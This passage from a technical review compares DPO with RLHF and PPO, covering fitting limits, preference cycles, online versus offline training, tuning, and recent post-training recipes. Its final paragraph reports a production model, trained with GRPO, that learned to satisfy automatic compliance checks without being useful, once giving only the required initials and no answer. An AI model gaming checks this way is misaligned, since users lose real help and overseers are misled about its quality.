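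RDPO had the highest average win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ML-RDPO came second. Both beat DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only the labels, and a method that uses only the ratings.

Viano and colleagues motivate their work by pointing out that a preference label is the same whether both responses are good or both are bad. A model should arguably imitate both responses in the first case and avoid both in the second. But their losses use only the gap between the two ratings, so ratings of 9 and 8 have the same effect as ratings of 2 and 1. The losses don't use the quality of the preferred response, which Pan and colleagues found to be the most valuable information.

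### How often each comparison appears

If a model can represent the true rewards exactly, it doesn't matter how often each comparison appears, provided there are enough of them. A model that cannot represent the rewards has to misstate some preferences. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then chooses the implicit rewards that minimize

the sum over all comparisons of n · KL( true preference ‖ predicted preference )

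where n is the number of times the comparison appears. A common comparison therefore influences the compromise more than a rare one, even if the rare one matters more for the quality of the answers.

Their example with three responses, which showed that DPO can reverse a preference, illustrates this. The responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can rank either A or B first, but C is always in the middle.

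No value of θ fits all three comparisons. At β = 1, comparisons of A with C alone lead to θ = 1, comparisons of A with B to −0.5, and comparisons of B with C to −2. A mixed dataset leads to a compromise:

| Share of A–B, A–C and B–C comparisons | Probability of A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 54%, 16%, 30% | 1.87 |
| One third each | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
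| 90%, 5%, 5% | 19%, 50%, 31% | 2.20 |

Every row after the first assumes unlimited data with no labelling errors. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the reversal occurs when A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data, and at that threshold the policy does not move.

RLHF with the true rewards would put 67% of the probability on B and reach an average reward of 2.42, whatever the mix of comparisons. This result assumes a perfect reward model. A reward model with limited capacity would also fit some comparisons at the expense of others, and the mix would influence that trade-off in the same way. RLHF therefore avoids the problem only if its reward model can represent preferences that the policy cannot.

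Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the rewards that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from replacing changes that the policy could make itself. In the example, the penalty requires δ to be equal for A and B. AuxDPO then fits all three comparisons exactly at θ = −0.5, whatever their frequencies, and the average reward is 2.20. This matches the RLHF solution only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

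They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4% of them correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The tests did not vary the frequency of comparisons, so they do not show that AuxDPO improved the scores by correcting for that frequency.

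Real datasets seldom compare the same responses many times. In practice, the frequencies that matter are probably those of broader comparisons, such as detailed versus brief answers.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A larger model can reduce the misfit in the example of A, B and C, but it cannot help when no set of scores fits the preferences. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. Shares this high are possible only if some people's own preferences form a cycle. Cycles with three equal shares of up to two thirds can arise even if every person has a consistent ranking, because people rank the responses differently.

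Each of these preferences has log-odds of 1, so the implicit reward of A should exceed that of B by 1, B's should exceed C's by 1, and C's should exceed A's by 1. These three differences add up to 3, but differences around a cycle add up to zero for any real-valued rewards.

If the three comparisons are equally common, DPO minimizes its loss by giving all three responses the same implicit reward. It then predicts 50% for every comparison, and its loss is log 2, or 0.69. A model that predicted 73% each time would have a loss of 0.58. Neither more data nor a larger network can remove this difference of 0.11.

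Wills and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They draw three responses at random, add the preference log-odds around the triangle they form and square the sum. The average of this square, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If all true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1−δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. For a large enough network, it is at most about 1/24 of the triangle-curl.

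In the example, random draws sometimes pick the same response twice, which lowers the average excess loss from 0.11 to 0.074. The triangle-curl is 2, so the bounds are 0.024 and 0.083.

With equal frequencies, the policy stays at the reference, which is harmless. But if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the other two pairs make up 10% each, the best implicit rewards put A 0.4 above C and C 0.4 above B. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with equal probabilities then writes A 98% of the time, although 73% of people prefer C to A. If most comparisons had been between B and C, it would have written B instead.

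RLHF has the same limitation when its reward model gives each response a single score. No one yet knows how much cycles matter for real preference data. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from a dataset to future work, and most datasets do not compare enough responses to the same prompt to reveal a cycle.

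## Whether the faults lie in the loss or in training offline

Preferences that form a cycle cause trouble for DPO and RLHF alike. DPO's other weaknesses could come from its loss, from the fixed pairs it trains on, or from poor tuning. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and keeps the rest the same:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
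|---|---|---|
| The loss | Use another loss on the same fixed pairs | Better answers |
| Fixed pairs | Keep the loss, but train on responses that the current model writes | Better answers |
| Poor tuning | Search the settings of every method equally thoroughly | Smaller differences between methods |

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, while online training uses new responses from the policy. The two causes can also combine, since a flaw in the loss may do harm only when training is offline. Comparing DPO with PPO can't isolate the effect of the loss, because PPO also trains on new responses and adds a reward model. Online DPO keeps the same loss, but the new responses need labels, which usually come from a reward model trained on the original pairs.

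### Tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues ran PPO and DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO also beat iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own responses, by 36% to 28%.

A reward model that played no part in training also scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the dataset's preferred responses:

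| Training | Reward | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 27% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 22% |

Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO, but its win rate against the preferred responses was no higher than DPO's. The measured benefit of the new responses therefore depends on the judge.

PPO had a clearer advantage in programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts:

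| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

On the hardest problems, the largest model solved 9.1% after PPO, 3.9% after SFT and 3.7% after iterative DPO.

Both methods used test cases to decide which programs were correct, so a poor reward model cannot explain PPO's lead. But the methods differed in their training data as well as their loss. PPO trained on the model's own programs. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and if all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred response. On hard problems, DPO therefore learned partly from text the model had not written.

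Tuning PPO made a larger difference than the choice of method. With the largest model, the first version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory problems, less than half as many as SFT. Normalizing the advantages, which estimate how much better a response did than expected, raised this to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 16 points higher than the first version, so a comparison with badly tuned PPO can make DPO look much better than it is.

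The step-by-step tuning covered only PPO, although DPO can also use a moving reference, as TR-DPO does. Unequal tuning may therefore account for part of PPO's lead in programming. It probably matters less in dialogue, where tuning raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO scored above both forms of DPO even before tuning.

### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on more kinds of data. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 and used each of five datasets both to train the policy with DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

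| Preference pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of preference pairs mattered far more. In a wider test of 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on which one it was trained on.

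The average difference is small, but the differences in individual skills are larger. PPO did better in coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, mostly because DPO lowered the SFT model's score. The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding, while the DPO models averaged 43.5 and the PPO models 46.4. PPO was also 1.3 points better in reasoning, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

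This design uses the same human or AI judgments for both methods, but PPO still differs from DPO in its loss, its use of newly generated text and its separate reward model. When Ivison and colleagues changed only the reward model, from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters, PPO's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was much better at picking the best of several answers from the SFT model, but most of this improvement did not carry over to the policy trained with PPO.

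### The same loss with fixed and new responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, isolated the effect of fixed data more directly by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy throughout training.

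At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and they reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarization and helpful dialogue. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for those runs but used a single configuration for the online ones.

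Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run and used those pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage of online training disappeared on three of the four datasets, although the responses and labels were the same. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data came close to online training. Light shuffling did little harm. For the most part, then, the advantage depends on the pairs resembling what the policy writes at that point in training, not on wider coverage.

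Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built another fixed dataset from the responses of the finished online policies, which had high win rates, but a policy trained on it improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pan and colleagues found that good preferred responses help most, but they paired good responses with bad ones. In Tang and colleagues' dataset, the same strong policy wrote both responses in a pair, so the pairs probably contained few of the starting model's own mistakes. Pairs written by the starting policy did improve offline training.

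The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not compare two responses. This is strong evidence that fixed data cause part of the problem whatever the loss. But the experiments used T5 models, which were already far from the state of the art in 2024.

Sampling new responses during training also helps constrain the probabilities that the pairwise loss leaves free. If training accidentally makes an unrated response more likely, an online policy will soon generate it, and the preference model will label it.

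However, online training did not remove every symptom, as output quality still peaked and then declined. The dataset's preferred responses also became less likely even as the policies' own answers improved, which is further evidence that likelihood displacement can be harmless.

### Whether rewards are easier to learn than policies

The online advantage is puzzling because the new labels contain no new human judgments. A reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and can only lose information along the way. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under these conditions:

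- The reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every step.
- The policy network can represent the best solution.

This result does not depend on the amount or coverage of the data. If online training does better in practice, at least one of the result's conditions must not hold.

They tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the same DPO loss and settings throughout. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10–12 points in win rate, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the number of human-labelled pairs. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had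 already finished offline DPO, while a second epoch on the original pairs did not achieve the same result.

The experiment changes the quality of the responses as well as their source. If the reward model's scores were normally distributed, the best of 25 summaries would score about two standard deviations above the average, so the online pairs had unusually good preferred responses and wide gaps in quality.

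Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage:

- **Better regularization.** Both kinds of training used the same regularizer, and adding a KL penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, had not closed the whole gap.
- **Easier optimization.** Nearly tripling the amount of online data by adding more prompts barely improved the result.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** They repeated the test with pairs that the SFT model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. Online DPO still improved the finished DPO model.

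The last experiment also supports the view that fixed data is at fault. When the SFT model had written the original pairs, online DPO starting from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. Much of the usual advantage of a single online round may therefore come from replacing other models' text with the policy's own.

Swamy and colleagues prefer another explanation, based on a generation–verification gap. Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn a good judging rule from fewer pairs than the policy would need to learn directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a policy has to estimate at each token how good the finished response will be.

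Several results fit this account. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same network. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected its best summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

The account also implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of only two words, and a round of online DPO improved the offline model by about 1 point at most. They then rewarded overlap with a human-written summary, so that a perfect judge would need to know that summary. Online DPO brought no improvement in this second test, although an extra epoch of offline DPO helped a little.

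The two-word test is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would also expect a smaller gap if fixed data were the cause. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible, so fixed pairs cover them better and the policy is less likely to drift into unrated text. The overlap test is harder to explain by fixed data, because the policy wrote its own pairs, and a further online round had helped with such pairs when GPT-4o judged quality. Neither test measures how complex the reward or the policy is, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the other causes may still contribute.

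### When the models cannot represent the answer

The equivalence proof also fails if a network is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method then does better. They assume unlimited Bradley–Terry preference data and exact optimization, and measure the true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
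|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

The lower left cell includes the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO preferred the second-best response to the best. In that example, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent, while DPO fits the comparisons as well as it can. Sampling new responses during training does not always fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO is no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's.

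In the lower right cell, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Online DPO can then beat both, because it fits preferences most closely on the responses the policy currently generates. The table therefore gives no general reason to prefer RLHF. To choose between them, a team would have to know which of its models is more limited, and the theory provides no way to measure this in advance.

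Shi and colleagues also compare how much data the methods need when both networks are adequate. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. The error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n for the best reward learner and d/n for DPO, where n is the number of preference pairs. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, DPO needs about 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants. DPO does not benefit from the simple reward because the policy's choice of the first token also depends on what is likely to follow.

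That advantage requires the reward learner to search over which features matter, which is impractical at scale. For an efficient learner, the proven error bound shrinks only in proportion to √(k log d/n). The lower bound on DPO's error applies only from roughly d² pairs, or a million in this example. At that point the guaranteed error is about 0.008 for the efficient reward learner and 0.001 for DPO, again ignoring constants, so the theorem does not prove that ordinary reward modelling needs less data than DPO.

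Shi and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that claim. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, and a separate reward model learned the preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. In another test, RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak. Both results match the table, but the models are small and the researchers imposed the limits deliberately. They suggest that a weak reward model also helps explain why DPO beat PPO in the original 2023 experiments.

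### How much online training and equal tuning recover

DPO is still reasonable to defend given these results. Offline DPO needs much less computing power than PPO, so a difference of 0.7 points may not justify using PPO. Teams with more computing power can also keep the DPO loss and replace the fixed pairs.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) supports that choice. It reports that iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline DPO did. It also reports that a separate preference model judged newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, much as Swamy and colleagues had found. Its method, DP3O, is meant to bring these advantages to offline training.

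Training can also be partly online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, which gives the copy of the model that writes the responses the latest parameters every s steps. The method is fully online at s = 1 and close to ordinary iterative DPO when s is large. The light-shuffling result suggests that a moderate delay in updating this copy should do little harm.

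DPO also becomes more like reinforcement learning when the model writes its own pairs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO with two responses per prompt is equivalent to online DPO. This equivalence makes it harder to blame the DPO loss alone, but iterative DPO's poor results on APPS show that partly replacing the data is not always enough.

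Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct alignment algorithms, varying the loss while keeping the preference pairs fixed. If DPO's loss were the main problem, some of the alternatives should have done clearly better, but tuning removed most of the differences. All the training was offline, so the study cannot show how much performance all eight methods lose by using fixed pairs.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also suggest that losses comparing the two responses keep an advantage because scoring each response separately wastes model capacity. Separate scoring keeps pushing the preferred response up and the rejected one down even when their order is already right, which can shift all the scores for a prompt without improving the ranking. Such shifts don't affect a pairwise loss. They expect this to matter mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, since an easy task leaves capacity to spare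 and a very hard one leaves too little for either method. Because a common shift doesn't change DPO's loss, both probabilities in a pair can also fall, so the property behind likelihood displacement may be an advantage here.

### DPO in models from 2025 and 2026

DPO is still used, usually as one of several training steps. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key parts of modern post-training recipes.

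The Olmo 3 team uses DPO after SFT to improve the open model's reasoning, not just to match human preferences. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further imitation of the available good responses no longer helped, so the team paired them with much worse ones. This approach, called delta learning, assumes the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either response. Pan and colleagues found the reverse, but their starting model's own responses were much worse than the preferred ones, so it could still gain a great deal by imitating them.

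*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on Olmo's pairs, which contrast reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning by a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first, DPO left it less accurate than the SFT model, although the same recipe had worked on an ordinary dense model. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because their settings suited the higher learning rates of earlier training stages. When the team turned these mechanisms off, DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning. Neither the DPO loss nor the fixed pairs seem to have caused the failure.

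Other teams have replaced DPO or do without it. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with an open reward model, which scores the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset, and penalizes long answers. Mellum 2's training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoids the noise of a learned reward model.

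*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a company's self-hosted model, says the team abandoned DPO because, on instruction-following data, it did not improve compliance and made answers about 1.5 times as long. The team switched to a form of GRPO that rewarded responses for passing automatic checks. Measured compliance rose quickly, but the model had learned to satisfy the checks without being useful. In one case it produced only the initials that the instructions required and did not answer the user's question.
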